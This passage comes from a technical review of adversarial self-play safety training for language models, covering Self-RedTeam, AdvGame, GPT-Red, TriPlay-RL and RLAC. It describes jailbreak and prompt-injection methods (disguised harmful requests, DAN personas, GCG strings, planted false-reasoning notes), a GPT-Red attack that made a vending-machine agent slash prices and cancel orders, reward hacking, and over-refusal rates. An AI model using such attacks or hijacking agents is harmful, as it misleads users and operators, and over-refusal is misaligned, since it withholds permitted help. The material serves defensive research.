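| Judgements of refusing a harmless request | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The trained model's combined score was well above the official model's, but the trained model refused harmless requests about three times as often. This increase of 7 percentage points exceeded the experiment's limit of 5, although the chosen version had passed the same check on the development questions. The development and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so a test on new kinds of requests would probably be harder.

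### Choosing a route

| Route | Cost | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise once | At least two extra generations per request | Cannot damage the learner's weights | Later requests gain nothing |
| Imitation | One critique and revision per example | Stable, with no reward to exploit during training | The learner copies false corrections |
| Preference pair | As for imitation, plus a frozen copy of the learner | Shows the learner what to avoid | It learns incidental differences, such as length |
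| Numerical reward | Many answers and verdicts throughout training | Can find answers better than any available revision | Reward hacking |
| Critique in context | A numerical reward plus a critique of each draft | Produces a signal on very hard queries | The learner obeys false critiques |
| Deletion command | Examples with marked faults, then reinforcement learning | Keeps the sound parts of an answer | It depends on locating the fault correctly |
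| Agent-designed fix | Many complete training runs | Addresses a pattern of faults | The agent optimises or cheats the test |

Each model that Sel and colleagues trained took about 250 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 550 of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was worth the extra compute for ordinary harmful requests but brought no benefit against the inserted attacks, so it makes sense to test the supervised model before starting it.

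The automated research agents' choices also give some evidence about which route works. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation when it scored better. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic explains that the agents produced cleaner examples by adjusting the model's internal activations while it wrote them. The agents tended to follow the research literature, so these figures partly reflect what was already popular. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

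A trainer working on the medical summaries could start by training the learner to imitate revisions that pass a check against the abstract. If the learner still makes the same errors, the trainer can build preference pairs from the revisions and the failed drafts already on hand, matching them for length. Reinforcement learning is worth trying once the judge can reliably distinguish a faithful summary from one that merely sounds cautious.

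## Training attacker and learner against each other

SEAS updated the attacker and the learner only after each round. Rounds can be as short as a single batch. The two models can be separate networks or one network with two sets of instructions. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and GPT-Red differ on these points, but in all three the standard for success stays fixed while the models train.

### Taking turns or learning together

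When the models take turns, as in TriPlay-RL, one trains while its opponents stay frozen. Each phase is then ordinary training against a fixed opponent, which is easy to run and debug. But the frozen opponent can't adapt. If the learner finds an easy defence, such as refusing everything that resembles the current attacks, it keeps earning reward for that defence until the attacker's next turn. In simultaneous training, both models update after the same batch, so a defence that works on one batch may fail on the next.

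*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* compares AdvGame, the simultaneous training method it introduced, with LifelongSA, a turn-taking method from 2025. LifelongSA freezes one model and fine-tunes the other on samples that pass a filter. It does this for two rounds, retraining the learner from scratch each time. Attacks from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded 1.3% of the time against the final LifelongSA model and 7.4% against AdvGame's. But LifelongSA's model answered 11.2% of harmless requests that look like attacks, while AdvGame's answered 69.9%. On Arena-Hard, LifelongSA scored 4.4 and AdvGame 41.0.

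The order of updates may have little to do with this difference, because the two methods also use different training algorithms and slightly different starting models. Neither this paper nor the one on Self-RedTeam tests both schedules with everything else equal, so the case for simultaneous training rests more on argument than on experiment.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues train a single Qwen or Llama model to attack itself. The training proceeds as follows:

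1. A program draws a seed from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. For half of the seeds, the model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless. The other seeds go to the learner unchanged, so that it also practises on plain requests.
3. The same model receives the learner's instructions and answers.
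4. WildGuard, a fixed classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the query is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared weights with the rewards from both roles.

In either role, the model reasons privately before it writes. If the learner could read the attacker's reasoning, it could find out whether a query was harmful without learning to recognise harmful queries.

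Two parts of the reward depend on the outcome of the exchange:

H = +a if the answer is harmless, −a if it is harmful

F = +b if the learner refuses a harmful query or answers a harmless one, −b otherwise

The totals are then

learner's reward = H + F + format

attacker's reward = −H − F + format + faithfulness

Each role gains c for following the required format and loses c for breaking it. The attacker also gains d if the classifier puts the rewritten query in the same class as its seed, and loses d otherwise. Liu and colleagues don't state a or b, so the example below sets all four to 1.

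The harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and the harmless seed asks for one that reads public government files. In every row, both roles follow the format and the attacker preserves the seed's intent.

| Exchange | H | F | Learner's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful query; the learner refuses | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful query; the learner writes the program | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
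| Harmful query; the learner explains how agencies protect their files | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless query; the learner writes the program | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless query; the learner refuses | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, a safe and informative reply oddly earns less under these rules than a bare refusal if the classifier doesn't count the explanation as a refusal.

The two rewards add up to 3 in every row, so whatever one role gains, the other loses. This changes if the attacker turns the harmless seed into a harmful request. If the learner complies, the attacker earns 2 even after the penalty for changing the intent, as much as it would earn by keeping the intent and provoking a needless refusal. With equal amounts, the faithfulness term therefore reduces the reward for changing the intent but doesn't prevent it. In the experiments, faithfulness fell markedly when Liu and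 colleagues trained the attacker alone against a frozen learner.

One network now has to learn from opposite rewards. Liu and colleagues handle this by normalising the advantages separately for each role P:

normalised advantage = (A − mean of A in role P) / (standard deviation of A in role P)

Here A is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the learner refuses nine of ten harmful queries and complies with the tenth, and the attacker gets a reward of 0 for each failed attack and 4 for the successful one. The attacker's rewards average 0.4, the learner's average 2.6, and the average over both is 1.5. Each failed attack is 1.5 below the shared average and the successful one is 2.5 above it, so most of the attacker's signal would push the model away from what it wrote as the attacker. If the attacker's own average is used instead, a failed attack is only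 0.4 below and the successful one is 3.6 above, so training concentrates on the attack that worked. Liu and colleagues report that normalising the two roles separately was critical in practice.

### What self-play added

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only one side. Their learner-only baseline used the same kind of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows results for the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. "Ordinary examples" means 30,000 additional normal requests with answers written by the starting model. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

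| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Learner only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Learner only, with ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
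| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by about 16 points. The reasoning format is a more likely cause than the contest with the attacker, which was probably not responsible. Training on fixed prompts lowered the score almost as much, while self-play without private reasoning did not lower it.

Adding the ordinary examples restored the conversation score but reduced the improvement on WildJailbreak by about a fifth. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, still fell from 80.4% before training to 74.3%, though general knowledge scores stayed the same.

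For this model, self-play without reasoning looks better than the full method, since it resisted more attacks and conversed about as well. The same isn't true for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 52.8% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests after self-play without private reasoning, compared with 93.6% after the full method.

Self-play's advantage over learner-only training also depends on the test. With ordinary examples added to both, self-play lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 4.5 to 13.3 points more than learner-only training did across the four standard models. On HarmBench, the two methods differed by at most 2 points, and learner-only training was slightly better for two of the models. The training seeds came from WildJailbreak, so part of the advantage may be familiarity with that dataset. Self-play also had 50% more training examples, because the attacker's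 rewrites were added to the fixed prompts. Without the ordinary examples, it took 44% to 48% longer to train.

The benefit for the attacker was clearer. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone against a frozen learner used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 29.8% of its attacks. Liu and colleagues summarise the spread as an effective number of tactics, 2^E, where E is the entropy of the distribution in bits. This number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. When the learner also changes during training, repeating one successful attack stops working, which discourages the diversity collapse that Perez and colleagues observed in 2022.

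But the self-play attacker's queries were only about 4% more varied than those of the model before training, by a measure based on embeddings. Self-play therefore seems mostly to preserve variety that training against a frozen opponent would destroy.

Liu and colleagues also tested the learners against attackers that adapt to their target. PAIR, in which a language model keeps refining a query based on the target's replies, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the trained 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8% against the original. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 66% of 50 harmful tasks, down from 76%. It's not surprising that Self-RedTeam helps less against long conversations, since it trains on single exchanges.

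### Why an equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues prove their safety theorem for an idealised version of the game. A judge gives each query x and answer y a reward r(x, y), which is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. A refusal earns exactly 0 because it is safe but not useful. The learner tries to raise the average reward, and the attacker tries to lower it.

Let V be the average reward at a Nash equilibrium. The proof has four steps:

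1. The learner could switch to refusing every query, which would give it a reward of 0 whatever the attacker does.
2. At equilibrium no switch helps the learner, so V must be at least 0.
3. Now suppose that the equilibrium learner gives an unsafe answer to some query x₀. The attacker could switch to sending x₀ every time, and the average reward would fall to −1. At equilibrium no switch helps the attacker, so V can be at most −1.
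4. V cannot be both at least 0 and at most −1. No such query exists, so the learner answers every query safely.

The result is attractive because a learner at equilibrium would be safe on all queries, including those the attacker never sends. Testing alone can't show this, because a test set covers only the queries in it.

The proof assumes a fixed answer to each query, but language models usually sample their answers. For sampled answers, the same steps prove only that the average reward for each query is at least 0. If safe answers to a query earned 0.5 on average, one in three answers could be unsafe and the average reward would still be 0.

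The judge's labels also determine which responses count as safe, so the learner could have merely adapted to WildGuard. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, and still scored it with WildGuard. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, slightly lower than the 48.9% after training with WildGuard. The improvement is therefore not just a result of adapting to one classifier, although both classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

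The theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and the trained models evidently didn't reach one. By the end of training, nearly all of the learner's answers to its own attacker were harmless, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training approaches the safe region. But WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against the finished models 21% to 54% of the time. An attacker at equilibrium would have switched to such queries, so the near-perfect score mainly shows that this attacker hadn't found them.

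The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. With the format and faithfulness terms added, one role's gain no longer always equals the other's loss, as the example of the cheating attacker shows. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the extra terms as rules that restrict which strategies the players may use, so that the remaining game is still zero-sum. However, training enforces these rules only through penalties, so it matches the restricted game exactly only as the penalties grow without limit.

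This repair also has a gap, because step 1 of the proof relies on a learner that refuses everything, while one of the appendix's example rules forbids refusing harmless queries. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a learner that refuses harmful queries and answers harmless ones safely. Such a learner plausibly exists, but the proof would have to assume it. The theorem is best read as a reason to let the attacker keep adapting, and the benchmark results are better evidence about the models.

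### AdvGame and aims that are not opposites

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, written mostly by researchers at Meta, argues that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong aim. If the attacker earns the opposite of the learner's reward, it can win easily by making the learner produce gibberish. The learner scores badly because gibberish is neither a good refusal of a harmful request nor a helpful answer to a harmless one, but the attacker's win reveals nothing about safety.

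AdvGame instead swaps the two standards for the attacker. A "deflection" here is a reply that declines the harmful part of a request and offers safe information on a related topic.

| Seed | The learner earns reward for | The attacker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting | Getting the learner to comply |
| Harmless | Complying | Getting the learner to deflect |

The attacker can now succeed only by making the learner mistake one kind of request for the other, and neither side benefits from gibberish. The swap also properly credits the informative reply that Self-RedTeam's rules would mark down.

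The judge in AdvGame compares texts instead of scoring them one at a time. For each seed, one step of training works like this:

1. The attacker writes two queries, and the judge checks whether each keeps the meaning of the seed.
2. The learner writes two answers to each faithful query without seeing the seed.
3. For each query, the judge picks the better answer by the learner's standard. The two answers become a preference pair for the learner.
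4. The judge compares the two winning answers by the attacker's standard. The query that led to the better one wins, and the two queries become a preference pair for the attacker.
5. An unfaithful query always loses to a faithful one. If both are unfaithful, the trainer discards the seed.

Both models then train with a form of DPO. The attacker's comparison uses the learner's winning answers, so the attacker in effect trains against a slightly better learner than the current one.

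The queries and answers come from a moving average of each model's recent weights rather than its latest weights. This prevents either model from adapting too strongly to the other's last update.

AdvGame's theory also describes an equilibrium, but with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the learner could give any probability to any text, its best strategy would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(R/β)

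where π₀ is the starting model, R is the learner's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used β = 0.1. If a safe answer earns 1 more than an unsafe one, its odds relative to the unsafe answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Unsafe answers become rare at this equilibrium but never impossible, so AdvGame has no counterpart to the guarantee in Self-RedTeam's theorem. A real learner also has to guess from the query whether the seed was harmful, which the formula takes as known.

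The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, using the paper's results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first five rows give the percentage of attacks that succeed. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. GCG searches for character strings, often unreadable, that make the target comply.

| Test | Qwen, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
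|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

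AdvGame did much better on attacks written in ordinary language, the kind its attacker produces, but no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG's strings. The Llama version also remained weak against the persona prompts and refused about 30% of the harmless requests that look like attacks. The paper attributes these refusals to a weaker attacker, which probably generated too few convincing examples of such requests for the learner to practise on.

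The Qwen comparison is more reliable than the Llama one because the Meta team tested a Qwen model supplied by Liu and colleagues, who made Self-RedTeam, but trained its own Llama version from the public code. That Llama version answered 72.8% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, compared with the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report for theirs. Different judges may explain some of this gap, but the Meta team's version was probably also worse.

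AdvGame also used far more compute than Self-RedTeam. Its runs used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, while a Self-RedTeam run used 4 GPUs for about two to four hours. AdvGame's judge for the Qwen runs had 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Self-RedTeam's. Part of the improvement could therefore come from more training and a better judge rather than from the rules of the game.

The paper's ablations on Qwen give a better idea of which parts matter. The first three columns again show the percentage of attacks that succeed.

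| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Latest models generate the data, without averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Training the attacker helped, but less than one would expect from the argument for using a changing opponent. With an attacker that was not trained to attack, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 16.6%. Training the attacker lowered it by another 8 points and made almost no difference on HarmBench. Pairwise judgments and averaging had much larger effects than training the attacker.

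Validation rewards looked better with separate scores than with pairwise comparisons, but the learner trained on separate scores was less safe and less useful. The two versions used different judges, so their reward curves were not comparable, and a trainer looking only at rewards would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which judge was better. The Meta team takes the mismatch as a sign that models can exploit separate scores more easily.

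Averaging does not always help either. When the team trained AdvGame with GRPO instead of DPO, using data from averaged models raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. GRPO apparently needs answers from the current model, while DPO can use answers from slightly older versions.

### Shared or separate weights

Sharing weights saves memory, and Liu and colleagues also hope that a model attacking itself will expose its own blind spots instead of adapting to another attacker's typical attacks.

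Safety training interfered with the attacker's role in the Llama models. The shared model refused to write an attack in 25.3% of 4,527 sampled attempts, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. Starting from a Llama model with its refusals removed lowered the rate to 7.2%. Liu and colleagues regard this as a minor problem because the learner still improved, but a quarter of the attacker's turns on Llama produced nothing useful. Separate weights don't automatically solve the problem, since the Meta team also found that the standard Llama model refused to write attacks. They used a version without refusals as AdvGame's attacker. Because the attacker and learner were separate networks, they could do this without weakening the learner.

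Sharing also leaves the attacker inside the model that people will use. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a model which writes harmful attacks under the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a learner. That may be too strong, because training can tie the attacks to particular instructions, but anyone who has the weights can supply those instructions. To reduce the danger, Liu and colleagues recommend instructions that block the attacker's prompts, a classifier that monitors the output, and restricted access to the weights.

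There is little evidence that separate weights also produce a safer learner. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the GRPO version of AdvGame. On Qwen, AdvGame reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 41.1% to 22.3%, but that of HarmBench attacks only from 16.8% to 14.9%. AdvGame also used different aims for the attacker and a different judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights.

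Deciding whether the attacker and learner should share weights is easier when the attacker's skill is harmless. An attacker that asks for misleading summaries of the dulaglutide trial would do little damage if misused, so a team working on medical summaries could use one model for both roles to save memory. A team training against requests for dangerous help has a good reason to use a separate model for the attacker.

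### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger system, with one attacker and many learners. It focuses on prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack a model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. It used computation on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs after pre-training.

Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the target responds and tries again. It earns reward for causing a valid failure. The learners earn reward for resisting the attack and for completing their original task, so a learner can't maximize its reward by ignoring everything it reads.

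All of these models train at the same time. Because the learners vary, the attacker gains less from specialising in one model's quirks. According to Wallace, GPT-Red's attacks also work in scenarios and against models that were not in its training.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that users can't access its attacking skills. After the self-play ended, GPT-Red generated prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. The overall process therefore combines both schedules, since the attacker and its practice opponents learned together, while GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from an attacker that had finished learning. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3.

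To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI recreated a 2025 contest in which people tried to hijack models with hidden instructions. The target was GPT-5.1, which came before these training rounds. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so the result is good evidence of general skill. The chance of breaking a scenario at least once also depends on how many attacks each side tries, so the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is six times as good per attempt.

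GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used the attacks on the live machine. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the agent's developer, Andon Labs.

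The learner seems to have improved greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in improper refusals in its tests. That failure rate is per attempt, so an attacker that can try thousands of times may still get through.

The rate also depends heavily on which attacks are counted. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports OpenAI's results for some of the strongest attacks. More than 90% of them worked against GPT-5, and just under 23% worked against GPT-5.6. For one family of attacks, which plants false notes that look like the target's own reasoning, OpenAI reports success rates that reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 and were below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These are large improvements, but the remaining failure rates are far higher than one in 2,000.

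The final learner in SEAS resisted the first attacker but not the newest one, and GPT-5.6 could have the same problem. GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its resistance to GPT-Red doesn't show how well it would resist a later attacker trained to beat it. OpenAI expects better learners to produce stronger attackers and plans to keep training new ones.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that use images or at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes has it search for variations on one of these. A second team independently found a very similar version of the false-reasoning attack at around the same time, so outsiders can discover at least some of what GPT-Red finds without OpenAI's computing budget.

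OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, which is sensible because it was trained to hijack other models. Other researchers therefore can't run it to check the reported success rates. They can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, and long conversations and images would be good places to start.

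## Training the critic along with the other roles

Because Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and GPT-Red use a fixed standard for success, a learner that trains for long enough is likely to find cases that the standard misjudges. Training the judge alongside the other models could correct those errors, but the judge may then drift away from what its designers wanted. Suppose the judge of the dulaglutide summaries gives slightly higher scores to confident wording and learns from its own earlier verdicts. The learner would write more confident summaries, which would become the judge's new examples of good work. This would strengthen the judge's bias, and scores would keep rising while the summaries got worse.

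### Oversight leagues

In *Hypothesis Subspace*, an online collection of alignment proposals, Bricman made an early case for training the judge along with the other roles, in a scheme called an "oversight league". The argument assumes that a sufficiently capable model can game any fixed evaluator. People can't improve their judgement quickly enough to keep up, so the evaluator has to improve automatically, and at least as fast as the model it evaluates.

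The scheme borrows from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which trained against a league of opponents. The evaluator trains against the current model to learn its latest tricks, and against earlier versions so that it doesn't forget old ones. It also trains against simulated future versions, which helps it avoid updates that the model could easily counter. The evaluator alone gets further training to keep it ahead of the model. In one form of this training, a program searches for inputs that the evaluator scores far too highly, and the evaluator learns to reject them. For the medical summaries, this might be a string of reassuring phrases with no findings in it.

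The proposal included no experiments, and it is unclear what standard the evaluator would learn. Many standards fit the same starting examples, and an evaluator that learns to reject more and more bad answers might not arrive at the standard people want. Bricman argues that the evaluator would have no reason to collude with the model, because the game is zero-sum and the evaluator also learns from data the model didn't produce. The outside data seems the more important safeguard, since without it nothing ties the evaluator to what people care about. The tested systems described below all have some tie of this kind, such as votes by other models, a check against Wikipedia or a large judge that never trains.

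### TriPlay-RL

TriPlay-RL starts with three copies of the same Qwen3 model, one for each role. A cycle has three stages:

1. The attacker trains for 200 steps. It rewrites harmful requests and sends them to the current learner and to fixed models from other families, and the evaluator classifies their answers.
2. The learner trains for 50 steps on queries from the newest attacker. It earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for an answer that is safe and helpful, again according to the evaluator.
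3. The evaluator trains for 50 steps on the queries and answers collected so far. Several outside safety models vote on whether each answer is safe, and other outside models separate bare refusals from useful guidance. The evaluator earns reward for giving the same label.

The evaluator therefore learns to imitate the outside models on the kind of answers that the players currently produce, and doesn't learn from its own verdicts. This limits drift, but the evaluator can't learn to recognise a fault that most of the outside models miss.

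The attacker's reward has three parts:

attacker's reward = Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ + meaning − diversity penalty

Rᵢ depends on how the evaluator classifies the answer of target model i, and wᵢ is that model's weight. The attacker gets the meaning term if another language model finds that the rewritten request keeps its original aim. The diversity penalty compares the query with earlier successful attacks. For a similarity of z it is

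penalty(z) = e^(kz) − 1, with k = ln(11/6)

Tan and colleagues apply this formula to shared word sequences, with a weight of 2, and to embeddings, with a weight of 4. If both similarities run from 0 to 1, a query that scores 1 on both loses 5 points, and one that scores 0.5 on both loses about 2.1. The printed similarity formulas have a minus sign that would reward copying, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that copying should be penalized.

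Because the learner's reward has three levels, GRPO can encourage or discourage refusals depending on the other answers in the group. Three refusals each get an advantage of about +0.6 if the fourth answer is unsafe, and about −0.6 if it is helpful. Training thus favours refusing until the learner finds a safe and useful answer. However, the seeds are all harmful requests, so the learner doesn't practise on harmless ones, unlike the learner in Self-RedTeam. Tan and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate.

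Over 16 cycles, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model, from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. GPT-5.2 judged these attacks, so the gains did not come only from exploiting mistakes by TriPlay-RL's own evaluator.

The learner also improved. Over ten cycles, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench. Its scores on coding, science, mathematics and instruction following changed by less than 1 point, although the smallest learner lost about 2 points in mathematics.

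| Evaluator size | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The test probably overstates the accuracy of all three evaluators. Tan and colleagues had a Qwen model write an unsafe answer, a bare refusal and a helpful answer to each request, then kept only the answers that a separate labelling system put in the intended class. This leaves out borderline answers, which are the hardest to classify. They don't explain the wide gap between the two larger evaluators. One possible explanation is that the smaller models often broke the required output format.

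It is also unclear how much the evaluator's training helped the other two models, because no experiment froze the evaluator alone. In the versions without the loop, only the attacker trained. The largest evaluator was already right 97% of the time, so further training could correct few of its verdicts. An ablation on the attacker does show that a changing opponent helps.

| Attacker trained with | Output diversity | Success against Nemotron Nano | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
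|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loop and diversity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

With neither the loop nor the penalty, the attacker sent almost the same query every time. It nearly always worked on the weaker model but almost never on Llama 3.1 8B. Tan and colleagues give the success rate on Llama as 2.8% in their discussion, but their table lists 0.2% and assigns 2.8% to the attacker with only the penalty. Whichever figure is right, most of the diversity came from the loop, which is consistent with the effect of self-play on the attacker in Self-RedTeam.

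The claim of "near-zero manual annotation" is fair only for new labels. People also supplied the starting requests, the rewriting techniques and the policy that defines an unsafe answer. The voting models appear to include Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for 14 categories of unsafe content, so the loop also depends on the labels and categories used to build that classifier. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's errors may grow from cycle to cycle. Their method also doesn't control how fast each model improves, so the learner could still outgrow its evaluator, which oversight leagues are designed to prevent.

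### One claim at a time

TriPlay-RL's evaluator classifies a whole answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, give their critic the narrower task of finding one thing wrong with it. A long answer has to meet many requirements at once. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if answer y to query x meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct only if the lowest R over all requirements is 1. Checking every requirement is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program, which can fail on any of endlessly many inputs. The critic therefore proposes a requirement that the answer is likely to fail, and an outside validator checks only that one:

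learner's reward = R(x, y, c)

critic's reward = 1 − R(x, y, c)

A reward of 1 means only that this critic didn't find a failure, and a real critic misses some. Passing its check would mean passing every check only if the critic found a failure whenever one existed.

For biographies, each requirement is that a particular claim is true. In one example, the learner wrote eight sentences about the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. The sixth sentence called her the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic overlooked this and disputed the opening description of her as a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it picked the sixth sentence and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. The validator handles such an objection in two steps:

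1. It checks that the sixth sentence really contains the disputed claim. Otherwise, the critic could win by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the learner.
2. It checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the learner earns 0.

The same biography lists Wadud as a professor at the University of Durham, but this verdict doesn't depend on whether that is true. The validator also ignores the critic's explanation, so the critic can still be right for the wrong reason. This is harder to do than when judging a whole answer, because the critic has to point to the false claim.

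The learner writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic disputes four claims in each. DPO then trains the learner to prefer passing biographies to failing ones, and the critic to prefer objections that the validator upheld.

Choosing the right claims matters because few of them are false. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims. If three are false, four claims picked at random include at least one of them 36% of the time. If only one is false, they include it 13% of the time.

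Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model that gives each answer a single score. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct | Outside checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
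| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than exhaustive checking and used less than a fifth of the checks, though it also has to run and train a critic. It was also more accurate in three runs with a smaller Qwen model, averaging 83.1% compared with 79.3% for FactTune-FS. The same fact-checking program was both the validator and the test scorer, so the learner may have benefited from some of the program's mistakes.

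The gap was smaller on descriptions of medical conditions, which are more like the dulaglutide summaries. RLAC reached 95.5% on these descriptions, FactTune-FS 94.5% and the untrained model 90.9%. For the summaries, the critic could dispute the claim that the drug helps patients lose weight, and the validator would check it against the abstract.

For code, the critic proposes an input on which the learner's program will probably fail. The validator runs the program and a reference program on that input, and counts it as a failure if their outputs differ. RLAC raised the average score on coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the tests supplied with the problems. It ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. However, the reference programs came from the same Qwen model that the learner started from, so the validator can miss a mistake that both programs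 share. It also penalises a correct answer when only the reference is wrong. A separate run with reference programs by GPT-4o reached almost the same average, 56.5.

The critic helps little if the validator is unreliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller Qwen model's share of correct claims fell from 61.9% to 60.7% during training.

### A pessimistic critic

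*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) presents SPAC, a method that uses only a fixed set of recorded preferences. Its critic estimates how good each answer is, like a reward model, and does not write criticism. It is designed to be pessimistic about the learner.

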